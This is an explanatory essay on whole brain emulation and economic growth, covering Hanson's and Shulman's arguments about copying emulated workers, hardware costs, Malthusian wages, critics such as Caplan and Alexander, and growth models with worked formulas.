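# Brain emulations that improve brain emulation: copying, hardware, redesign and the speed of economic growth

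## What is a brain emulation, and how could emulations speed up their own improvement?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave and work very nearly as that person would. Older texts call it an "upload", a "bot" or an "em". No human emulation exists. The idea interests economists and philosophers because an emulation of a skilled worker could do that worker's job, and because software is easy to copy. A company could make a thousand copies of one emulated engineer. Some of the copies might then work on emulation itself, or on the computers that run it, making later emulations cheaper or more capable. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) suggests that an economy staffed this way might double in size every few weeks.

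### What counts as an emulation

To emulate a brain is to scan it in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. Later work builds on this description, which comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The roadmap took the word from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by imitating the old machine's parts. An emulation matches the internal causes as well as the outward results, whereas a simulation need only match the results.

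They also state the distinction mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, and I its input. A rule f determines the brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output depends on its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same input and gives nearly the same output. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of states.

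Read strictly, this standard is too demanding, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error can grow until the model no longer matches the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such an emulation would say things the original could have said, though not necessarily what the original would have said on a given occasion.

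*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large language model trained on someone's diary, which would not be an emulation of that person. The model might imitate the diarist's style convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for research because much of the work depends on things the researcher has never written down.

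### Porting a mind without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that people could copy a brain before understanding it, much as programmers can port software they don't understand. Porting a program means moving it to a new machine or programming language. A programmer who knows the original language can do this piece by piece, without knowing what the program is for or why it works. In the brain, the counterpart of the language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Someone who knew how each kind of unit responds to its neighbours, and had a record of every unit in one brain and how they connect, could rebuild that brain without a theory of how the units produce memory or judgement. Hanson thought this might be easier than designing a human-level intelligence from scratch.

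Sandberg and Bostrom accept the comparison, but they say researchers would still need some understanding of function, if only to know which data matter and to tell whether the finished model works.

In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee (2011) raises the more basic objection that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both, whereas nobody designed the brain. Lee has a point, since a chip has a clean layer of bits and logic that lets a programmer ignore the electrical detail beneath it. The roadmap assumes that brains have a comparable layer, with "scale separation" between it and the smaller-scale processes that make no difference to behaviour. It acknowledges that emulation is infeasible if no such layer exists, as in a turbulent fluid. But separate scales also occur in nature without a designer. Chemists, for example, predict many reactions from concentrations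 alone, without following single molecules. Lee's argument therefore shows only that emulation might fail.

Most of the specialists at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap expected the level of detail an emulation needs to lie somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside parts of cells. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details matter as an open question.

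### What an emulation would require

In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) says a brain emulation requires a scan, a set of models and a great deal of computing power. The scan must record the position, type and connections of the brain's cells, with enough chemical detail to tell how they function. Present methods at this resolution destroy the tissue, because technicians must fix it and cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick. The models must cover every relevant type of cell and describe how incoming signals produce outgoing signals and change the cell's internal state. They must include update rules, which describe how synapses and neurons change with experience, because an emulation without them could not learn and would make a poor researcher. The computers must run all these models together, which takes fast parallel processing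 and very large memory. Zanichelli and colleagues add recordings of living brains to these requirements, because a wiring diagram alone does not determine many of the models' settings.

Nobody is close to meeting these requirements for a person. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, and a Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain still has five years of data collection ahead, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

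### Doing the job, conscious or not

The economic argument requires that an emulation do the original's work, but not that it feel anything. Sandberg and Bostrom treat these as separate levels in their scale of success. At one level, an emulation can fill a human social role, for instance by performing every task in some ordinary job. In the limiting case, people who knew the original could not tell whether they were talking to the original or the emulation. At another level, the emulation has experiences of its own. They judge that filling a social role does not depend on any strong metaphysical assumption.

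Brain emulation depends on the assumption that a computer can calculate whatever neurons do that affects behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, grants that if neurons did something uncomputable, no program could duplicate their function. If a duplicate is possible, he explains, theorists disagree about whether it would be conscious. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists, towards whom Chalmers leans, hold that the right causal organisation is enough. Both camps can still agree on how the duplicate would act, which is all that a forecast of research or factory output requires.

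Hanson has said repeatedly that he leaves consciousness aside. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a review at Econlib (2016) that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". This objection is much stronger against claims that emulated lives would be good, or that a person should want to become an emulation, than against claims about growth. Beliefs about consciousness could still affect how many people volunteer for scanning, though Hanson expected many people to believe that emulations have feelings, because an emulation must act as if it feels.

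### A short history of the argument

Hanson's 1994 essay, first published in the magazine *Extropy*, already discussed copying minds and running them fast, but focused on the effects on population, wages and human values. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap grew out of the Oxford workshop, which Hanson attended. It covered the technical side, as the participants had deliberately left social and economic effects for another occasion. In the same year, Hanson explained the economics to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He argued that only an innovation that replaced or greatly improved human labour could speed up growth on the scale of the industrial revolution, because wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries.

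The claim that emulations would improve emulation became prominent in late 2008, when Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They mainly debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. To put the question in familiar terms, Hanson (2008) considered the case of emulations in *Emulations Go Foom*. Owners would assign their fastest emulations to urgent projects, including better emulation software and better computer chips. Hanson expected the world economy to settle into a new, much faster growth rate, with the easy improvements coming first and later ones getting hard to find. Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that the two debated again in person in June 2011 and that a book of the exchange followed in 2013. Hanson published his own book on the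 subject, *The Age of Em*, in 2016.

### The feedback loop

The most explicit account of the loop is a contribution to the 2008 debate by Carl Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. Human engineers, perhaps a few thousand of them, build the first working emulations. At first an emulated engineer costs more to run than a human engineer costs to employ, and little changes. The loop starts when the running cost falls below the wage:

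1. The project finds it cheaper to run another copy of an emulated engineer than to hire a person, and its research staff grows.
2. The emulated engineers look for ways to run emulations on less hardware, to design faster chips, or to make emulated brains work better. Other emulations help to build more computers.
3. As their results come in, each emulation costs less to run or accomplishes more.
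4. The same spending now supports more workers, or better ones, and these go back to research and building.

At this point, the project can run as many experts as it has machines for, so computing hardware replaces expert labour as the scarce input.

Shulman reduced the software side of this to three quantities. Let s be the research done so far, in researcher-years; let h be the hardware base, the stock of computers available to run emulations; and let e be the emulation efficiency, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The research staff then numbers h × e, and research accumulates at the rate

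ds/dt = h × e(s),

where e(s) shows that efficiency itself depends on how much research has gone before. Suppose that a project owns 10,000 units of hardware and each can run one researcher at human speed. It gets 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year. If the findings double the efficiency, it gets 20,000 the next year without buying a single chip.

In this equation, whether progress accelerates depends on how much efficiency each further researcher-year yields. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, the added researchers cannot make up for it and progress slows, as Shulman acknowledged. Steady doubling would require e to rise with s in one specific way. He expected a large hardware base to favor acceleration, since each gain in efficiency would then add many researchers at once. For simplicity, he also held h fixed over the short run, but h would grow too in a whole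 economy where emulated workers make computers as well as programs.

### Subjective time

An emulation can run faster or slower than a living brain. Its speed-up is the ratio of subjective time, which is time as the emulation experiences it, to calendar time. An emulation with a speed-up of 16 lives through a subjective year in just under 23 calendar days. At 16 million, one of the examples in Hanson's talk, a subjective year takes about two seconds. An emulation in slow retirement would have a speed-up below one, so the world would seem to it to move faster than normal.

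Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If that is right, hardware that supports h × e emulations at human speed supports h × e / k emulations at k times human speed. The 10,000 units above could run 10,000 researchers at human speed or ten at a thousand times human speed, with the same total subjective working time.

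One fast emulation and several slower copies are not always equally useful, even when their total working time is the same. Shulman's project would run an emulation fast while it learned an unfamiliar field, then copy it so that the copies would not have to repeat the learning. Hanson doubted that a large increase in speed would be worth the cost of the hardware for work alongside ordinary people or on physical processes that cannot be sped up.

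### Copies, hardware and changed brains

Three channels feed the loop, and they act on different things.

Copying an emulation increases the number of workers. The copy is a second running instance that starts out identical to the original and diverges as its experiences differ. It has the original's training, so it is ready to work. Copying by itself doesn't make any worker faster or more capable, and each running copy needs hardware.

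With better or more hardware, an owner can run more emulations or run them faster. More efficient emulation software has the same effect as adding machines. The size of the research staff is the product h × e, so doubling both hardware and efficiency gives four times as many researchers.

Changes to the emulated brain itself could improve its abilities. Porting is attractive because it lets engineers copy a mind without understanding it, but this also makes such changes the hardest to foresee. Engineers could duplicate the mind and speed it up, but they would have little idea what to alter to make it think better. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore assumes that only a limited set of "tweaks" would be useful in the early period.

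Yudkowsky, replying to Hanson in 2008, doubted that the channels would stay so separate. To him, the emulations Hanson described seemed to be merely people on a different material, and their economy "more of the same but faster". But Hanson also expected engineers to cut the cost of emulation by several orders of magnitude, and Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could strip that much out of a working mind without driving it insane would know enough to upgrade it. Hanson answered that the savings would come from removing excess detail, since the first emulation would probably carry far more than it needed. In that case engineers could find large savings while learning little about how the mind works, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implies that research on cheaper emulations would soon produce more capable ones too.

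## How quickly could one trained worker become millions?

Each human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate. A copied emulation already knows what the original knew, so it can start work as soon as it has a computer to run on. Hanson concluded in 1994 that an emulated population could grow as fast as factories could make artificial brains and bodies. The remaining limits would be that someone must want the copies and pay for the hardware, and that the emulation may have to agree to be copied.

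Copying would be quick, since doubling the number of files 21 times turns one into more than two million. Building machines to run the copies would take longer. If an economy's hardware can run 2,000 emulations at human speed, and its capacity doubles every year, it can run 2,048,000 after ten years (2,000 × 2¹⁰). If two million suitable machines already stood idle, getting two million copies running would take only as long as sending out the files and starting them.

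Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

### Training one worker for ten thousand jobs

Suppose one emulation studies a new field for a subjective year (8,760 hours), and its owner then makes 10,000 copies. That comes to about 53 minutes of study per worker, whereas 10,000 human students would need a year each. If the emulation ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would finish its year of study in less than nine hours of calendar time.

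Employers could train many emulations to find the best worker, even if much of that training was wasted. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects them to want wide variation among trainees but very little among workers, because a poor trainee wastes only one course of training and an exceptional one can be copied to fill every post.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's 1994 essay illustrates the economics of copying with an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start with none of these.

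1. The lawyer asks whether the copy would find its life worth living. She agrees if its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.
2. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need any money to start with. It can borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist.
3. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and the one after that. Each new lawyer adds to the supply of legal work and pushes the wage down a little.
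4. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest income at which she would still agree to it.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, an emulation's hardware and power cost $20,000 a year, and an emulated lawyer wants another $10,000 to make life worthwhile. She will agree to more copies until the wage falls to $30,000. If a second emulated lawyer is equally good but content with $2,000 above the cost of hardware and power, her copies will keep coming until the wage reaches $22,000. By then the first lawyer's copies and most human lawyers will have left the trade. There will be more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them will be copies of the second lawyer.

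The argument requires more than one willing lawyer. A single emulation, or a group of copies acting together, could limit copying to keep its wages high, much as a software company charges more than the cost of one more download. Hanson expects some families of copies to do this to recover the cost of their training. He therefore assumes enough competing emulations that they can't conspire. If no emulation knows contract law, a lender can also finance a copy from another trade to learn it, as long as the expected wage covers the cost of study.

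### Wages near the cost of hardware

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson put the result as a sum. Once factories can build the computers quickly, the wage for a job falls to

w = r + T/N + p,

where r is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, N is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra pay it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the work. If training costs $1 million and 10,000 copies share it, each copy must earn an extra $100 over its career. If only ten copies share it, each must earn an extra $100,000. Wages would therefore stay higher in small, specialised trades than in common ones.

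Talent would earn almost no premium. Able lawyers now earn more than janitors partly because few people can do a lawyer's job. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quoted at Econlib, Hanson reasons that the most skilled emulations can be as common as any others, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. He calls the resulting wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow output. For an emulation, subsistence is the cost of hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson estimates that by the time 1,000 people have been scanned to compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small changes to their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of that cost.

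Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's review, asked what all these workers would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied in the comments at Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly produces the means of subsistence, which here would be computers, power, cooling and buildings. His lawyer example shows why a lender would fund new copies, since the lender profits from each one as long as its wage exceeds the cost of running it.

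Low wages would also change who the emulated workers are. Most people would refuse to be copied into a life of hard work at subsistence pay. Those who accept would multiply, and Hanson expected the values of a few unusual people to become the norm among emulations. Lenders would speed this up by seeking able candidates with extreme or pliable values, who would be most likely to repay. But he did not expect the emulations most eager to copy themselves to dominate in the long run. An emulation that makes copies merely because it likes having them would run short of money, while a lineage that invests well could buy more copies later.

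### What ordinary people would earn and own

An ordinary person in the same trade would face the same falling wage, but would also have to pay for food and housing. Hanson thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. Rich people might also pay well for human servants and entertainers. But if machines could do every job, most people could not live on what they earned.

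Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a similar forecast for any software that can replace workers at every task, emulated or not. Let output be Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and copying multiplies the workforce by ten while capital and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by 10⁻⁰·⁴, a fall of about 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage stays the same, and better technology could raise it. Barnett thinks more capital and better technology could keep wages high for years, until land, energy and the limits of invention bring them down. He guesses a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years,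 and a two in three chance within 100. In Hanson's growth model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages also rise while computers mostly help workers and fall once computers mostly replace them.

The economist Pascual Restrepo is less gloomy about pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. As in Hanson's account, a human worker earns the value of the computing needed to do the same job, but average wages end up higher than before. In Restrepo's model, the stock of computers grows at a pace set outside the model, so the rent on a computer reflects what it can produce, whereas in Hanson's, factories build more machines whenever the rent exceeds the cost of making them. If Hanson is right about the factories, Restrepo's higher wages would not last.

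Labour's share of income goes to zero in Restrepo's model and rises in *The Age of Em*, mostly because Restrepo counts only human pay as wages, whereas Hanson includes the pay of emulations.

Forecasts for other kinds of AI often include some occupations that AI cannot take over. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay will fall towards the cost of computing for tasks whose results can be measured, and rise for tasks that are hard to measure. Workers who do hard-to-measure tasks would have less protection from emulations, because a copy of a shrewd negotiator would have the same skill even if nobody could measure what it consists of.

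Hanson hopes ordinary people could live off what they own. Land, company shares and loans to emulations would gain value about as fast as the economy grew, so even a small holding could soon support a comfortable life. In 1994 he advised readers to diversify, for instance by exchanging part of their future wages for shares in a fund. He preferred that governments accept emulations and copying, but argued that if voters forced politicians to act, a tax on emulations to compensate the losers would be better than a ban. People without assets would depend on such transfers or on charity.

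Caplan doubts that the owners would keep their wealth. Emulations would live through millennia in one calendar year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over that year would be around 40 percent, which corresponds to about a hundred generations with independent chances. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias that he had offered a "reasonable hope" and no guarantee.

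### Copied teams and one-day workers

Hanson expects most wages to go to the copies of about 1,000 people. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. Employers would often copy whole teams, because people who already work well together are more useful than the same people would be as strangers.

Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs 24 hours of hardware time at human speed. A copy that works the same eight hours and then ends needs only eight, so each hour of work takes a third as much hardware time. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, gives the example of a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep. The hospital saves the rested surgeon, runs a copy until it tires, lets it finish the operation, and replaces it with another fresh copy, so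 no copy has to sleep.

But ending the copy also loses whatever it learned that day. When another reader asked why anyone would keep an emulation running after a task, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Short-lived copies suit surgery better than they suit a research project that builds on last month's failures. However, Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience, so that after a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete and employers would go back to younger saved versions.

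### Would copies act as one organism?

Deleting copies after a day's work is much easier if they don't object. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion when it serves the group.

Such a group could save a member at its daily peak and use copies of that state for every short task, which Shulman thought might multiply productivity severalfold. It could also teach a million copies in different ways, test them, keep the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could try the equivalents of drugs or surgery in the same way, although most of these trials would leave the subject impaired or mentally ill. Shulman considered the gains from such experiments more important than the gain from rested workers because they accumulate.

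Loyalty would be another advantage, because the group could test one emulation's motives exhaustively, copy it, and replace every copy before experience changed its values. Because wages would be close to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity lead would let the group outbid independent emulations for computers until the independent ones could no longer afford to run.

Shulman didn't think this required a strange new psychology. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might see deletion as little worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier willing to die once for a country might also be willing to do so many times if other copies could carry on.

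Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and often unnecessary. Copies in different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into a single mind. A group that keeps returning to one template loses much of this learning, and the template that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist. He added that evolution has long shaped people to be loyal in teams, so making them more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

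Hanson argued that most of the gains are available through property, contracts and trade. An emulation can agree before copying that the copy will have certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay to live. He granted that many workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than strangers, but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

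Hanson has the stronger argument about scale, because history has many examples of loyal teams and very few of loyal empires. But contracts work only if the copies keep to them. A review in *Reason*, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, doubted that they would, since every short-lived copy is a fully aware person with its own identity. The review also noted that such a copy would have only the energy and computing time its task required, which would make revolt difficult. An employer would still need either tight control or workers who sincerely don't mind ending, and the second is a limited version of what Shulman described.

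### Similar minds, local knowledge and refusal

A million copies of one researcher can do a million researcher-years of work in a year, but they can't supply a million independent points of view. Given the same problem, many will try the same approach first and overlook the same alternative. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that this would be a handicap in creative trades, but he thought uniformity might help in routine ones, because a client who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the rest. Research includes both kinds of work. Identical workers are well suited to running ten thousand planned experiments, but deciding which experiments to plan benefits from people who disagree. Employers could copy several dissimilar researchers, and Hanson expects teams to mix thinking styles for this reason, but the number of different minds grows only with new scans.

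Copies also arrive without knowing the workplace. Hanson observed that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues. A fast emulation might get through the textbooks in an afternoon and then spend months learning the rest, because its first colleagues would be humans working at human speed. This delay occurs mainly once per workplace, since an employer can copy an emulation that has already learned the job there. It would slow the spread of emulations far more in the first years than in later ones.

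Many people would never agree to be copied, but Hanson's estimate needs only about 1,000 scanned people, roughly one in eight million of those now alive. They would have to be exceptionally able as well as willing, and the earliest scans would destroy the brain. In 1994 he suggested that many of the first people scanned might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if permission to experiment on their brains were easier to get.

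Those who do agree may insist on controls. A thief who stole one copy could make millions more and force them to work, so Hanson expects emulations to be wary even of travelling as data. Governments might also restrict copying, but he thought this would only move it elsewhere unless countries made strong agreements and used surveillance to enforce them.

### Caplan and Alexander on what the copies would be like

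Caplan's main complaint about *The Age of Em* is that Hanson reasons about emulations as if they were ordinary people, although employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. He suggests they would pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a further post at Econlib (2016), he argued that these copies would be slaves and remain so. An owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to see how much they achieved, and then threaten every other copy with torture if it achieved less.

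Hanson answered that slavery has been rare in history and that fear motivates people mainly in routine, physical work. He thought emulations would be most comparable to the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody gets good work from such people by threatening pain. He also argued that slavery is not very profitable when wages are near subsistence, since a free worker costs the employer little more than the hardware a slave would need.

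Caplan replied at Econlib (2016) that research on motivation is based on workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they delivered a bomb quickly under threat of execution. Soviet and Nazi labour camps produced little, he said, because their main aim was to crush enemies. Other slave owners often added rewards to their threats. Caplan's explanation was that an owner who doesn't know what each slave can do may set quotas too high and punish good workers. Copying would remove that ignorance, but this argument applies best to work with a known standard of achievement. In research, past copies can't show how long an undiscovered result should take. Caplan also concedes that the bomb is only one example.

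In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave another answer, which is that because the first scans kill the people scanned, either those people expect decent treatment or someone has to kill them against their will. This protects the first volunteers better than it protects their later copies, who have no such choice.

Hanson also challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged 80 percent of the claims on those pages wrong. Hanson counted the same objections and got 63 percent, half of which came from Caplan's belief that emulations would literally resemble robots.

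Alexander worries that the copies would not stay human for long. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one region of the brain, with no body to harm, and restore the worker from a saved copy if anything went wrong. They could also control the brain's reward centres so that the worker wanted only to do the task at hand. Alexander thinks competition would push employers to do both, and that the resulting workers would have little of what makes people matter.

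In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this underrates what ordinary minds do. He argued that breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, that a wandering mind finds problems and opportunities a focused one misses, and that friendships and office politics help people get things done. He pointed out that Alexander has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, and said an emulated economy would want many copies of him much as he is. This defence is strongest for research and management. It is weaker for an emulation that exists for an hour to carry out one narrow task, and Hanson expects these short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work.

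Neither critic gives a reason to expect fewer copies. Owners who don't need consent could multiply workers faster than Hanson's lawyer would allow, and drugged workers would need no leisure. But growth would be slower if frightened or narrowly focused copies turned out to be worse at finding new ideas.

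## Why would an economy grow faster if workers were made in factories?

Factories could double the stock of machines within months, but machines produce little without people to run them, repair them and find uses for them. Nobody can double the number of trained people that fast. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that this is why economies now grow mainly through innovation. With emulations, making more computers would amount to making more workers.

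A shortage of good land held back growth in farming economies. Farmers could raise large families and build more ploughs, but each extra farmhand added less to the harvest than the last. Industrial countries have enough land for their needs and can add machines rapidly, but Hanson thinks they can't add skilled labour fast enough.

### More machines, same number of workers

The formula behind Barnett's wage forecast also shows why extra machines are not enough. With exponents that add up to one, it is

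Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where K is again capital, L labour and A technology. The exponent α is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to capital. In a competitive market it also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly 0.3 in rich countries.

If the workforce and technology stay the same and α = 0.3, doubling capital raises output by only 23 percent, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Ten times as much capital about doubles output. A machinist gains a lot from a first lathe, less from a second, and almost nothing from a tenth.

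These diminishing returns eventually stop growth. If people save a share s of output Y and a share δ of capital K wears out each year, capital grows at the rate s·Y/K − δ. If s is 20 percent, δ is 5 percent and capital is worth three years of output, capital grows by about 1.7 percent a year at first. But output per unit of capital falls as machines accumulate, and by the time the capital stock is about 50 percent larger, all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines. Any further growth requires more workers or better technology.

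### Workers as a kind of capital

Now let a firm buy an emulated worker the way it buys a machine. Let P be the price of the hardware for one worker, and let V be the value of all capital, including that hardware, so V = K + P·L. (Human workers would soon be a small part of the workforce, so the formula leaves them out.) Investors get the most output by putting a share α of V into machines and the rest into workers. That gives K = αV and L = (1−α)V/P, and output becomes

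Y = B·V, where B = A·α^α·((1−α)/P)^(1−α).

The two exponents add up to one, so output is proportional to V. Doubling the capital doubles both the machines and the workers who run them, so output doubles too. B doesn't fall as V grows, so later doublings are no harder than earlier ones.

Economists call this an AK model, since they usually write it as Y = AK, with K standing for all capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the constant as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. The economy then grows at the rate

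g = s·B − δ,

which is the saving share times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation.

Suppose capital yields four times its own value each year, its owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out. The economy then doubles every ln 2 ÷ 4 years, or about 2.1 months, and grows 55-fold in a year. If the owners reinvest half, it doubles in about 4.2 months and grows roughly sevenfold in a year. Depreciation of 10 percent a year would hardly change either doubling time.

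### How cheap the workers must be

The value B = 4 is only an illustration. In 2019, American output was about $20 trillion and the capital stock about $70 trillion, an output-to-capital ratio of 0.29. An AK economy with that ratio and a saving share of 20 percent would grow by less than 6 percent a year, even before depreciation. Without diminishing returns, growth can continue, but fast growth also requires a high B, which depends heavily on how much a worker costs.

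Using the American figures and a labour exponent of 0.7, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth with AI workers reaches 30 percent a year if P is at most $150,000 × s^(10/7). With 20 percent saved, the limit is about $15,000 per worker. They estimate that hardware that matches the human brain's rate of computation costs about that much, if the software is as efficient as the brain. If an emulation needed ten times as much hardware, growth would be about 6 percent instead of 30 percent.

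Investors would start buying emulated workers at a much higher price. In the same figures, a worker adds about $78,000 of output a year and capital earns about 8.6 percent, so hardware for one worker would be a fair investment at $900,000 if it lasted as long as other capital and cost nothing to power. But at that price, saving 20 percent of output would expand the economy by less than 2 percent a year. The first profitable emulations would therefore add little to growth, but growth would speed up as the price fell.

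*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* makes a more detailed estimate based on the inputs each American industry uses. It finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year using today's production methods if it reinvested everything.

### Saving, delays and measured growth

The share of income that is saved could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, so shifting income towards owners could raise it. But workers who lose their jobs have less to save. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) therefore examines when the income from machines and artificial workers is enough to finance further automation. High returns would be a strong reason to save. In the example with B = 4, a dollar invested now would buy 55 dollars' worth of goods a year later.

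Investment delays reduce growth by a larger proportion when growth is faster. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which investment responds gradually to saving, and conclude that delays of a few years would leave growth at about 60 percent of what it would otherwise be. By their formula, if the typical delay is one year, the economy that would have doubled every 2.1 months doubles every 5.3 months instead.

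Official statistics might not show all of this growth. Statisticians calculate GDP growth by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending, so a good that doubles in quantity but takes 1 percent of spending adds only one percentage point. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell 2025) shows that measured growth can even slow while productive capacity accelerates. The gap between measured growth and growth in capacity should be smaller in an economy that spends most of its income on more factories and computers.

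### Hanson's model: computers as helpers, then as workers

Hanson developed an earlier and more cautious model. He announced a first draft of the paper, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on a mailing list in 1998, and later authors date it to 1998 or 2001. The model applies to any machine that can do human jobs, and Hanson gives emulation as one way to build such a machine.

Computers have raised wages for decades, although in Hanson's model they eventually replace workers. He explains the rise in wages by arguing that jobs complement one another, so doing one job better makes the others more valuable. When machines took over much of car assembly in the 1920s, designers and machinists earned more, while saddle makers earned less. In IEEE Spectrum, he pictures human jobs as land and machines as a rising sea. The sea has mostly taken a narrow strip at a time, raising the value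 of the land that remains. Emulations would have nearly the same abilities as people, so a small further rise could flood a wide plateau of jobs at once.

In the simplest version of Hanson's model, output and spending are

Y = A·L^a·K^b·M^c, with L = H + U,

Y = C + K′ + P·(M′ + U′).

Here M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, including education, H is human labour and U is labour by machines. C is consumption, P is the price of a computer, and a prime marks the yearly increase in a stock. The change happens in three steps:

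1. Computers are expensive at first, so nobody buys a machine worker and U is zero. People buy a few ordinary computers for the tasks that computers do best, and wages rise with output per person.
2. As P falls, investors buy more ordinary computers. Each one must earn enough to cover both the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper.
3. Eventually a machine worker can earn as much as an ordinary computer, and investors buy both. The supply of labour then grows as fast as investors want.

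Let g_A be the growth rate of general technology, g_H that of the human population, and d the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth is

(g_A + a·g_H + c·d) / (1 − b − c) before the change, and

(g_A + (a + c)·d) / (1 − a − b − c) after it.

Hanson sets a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02. Population grows by 1.5 percent a year, technology improves by 1 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, so d is about 35 percent. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, which doubles output in 16 years. The second gives a continuous rate of 45 percent, so output is 57 percent higher after one year.

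| Version of the model | Doubling time after the change |
|---|---|
| Main version | 18 months |
| Exponents a, b and c 20 percent larger | under 6 months |
| Some jobs stay with humans (human exponent 0.05) | 27 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 16 years |

Hanson calculated the first three results, and the last follows from his formula. The last result shows that the speed-up comes mostly from falling computer prices, which now make workers cheaper as well as machines. If computer prices stayed constant, the change would only shorten the doubling time from 24 years to 16. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson is somewhat more optimistic about this part of the effect, guessing that making workers quickly would by itself double or quadruple growth rates, with cheaper computing and faster innovation adding the rest.

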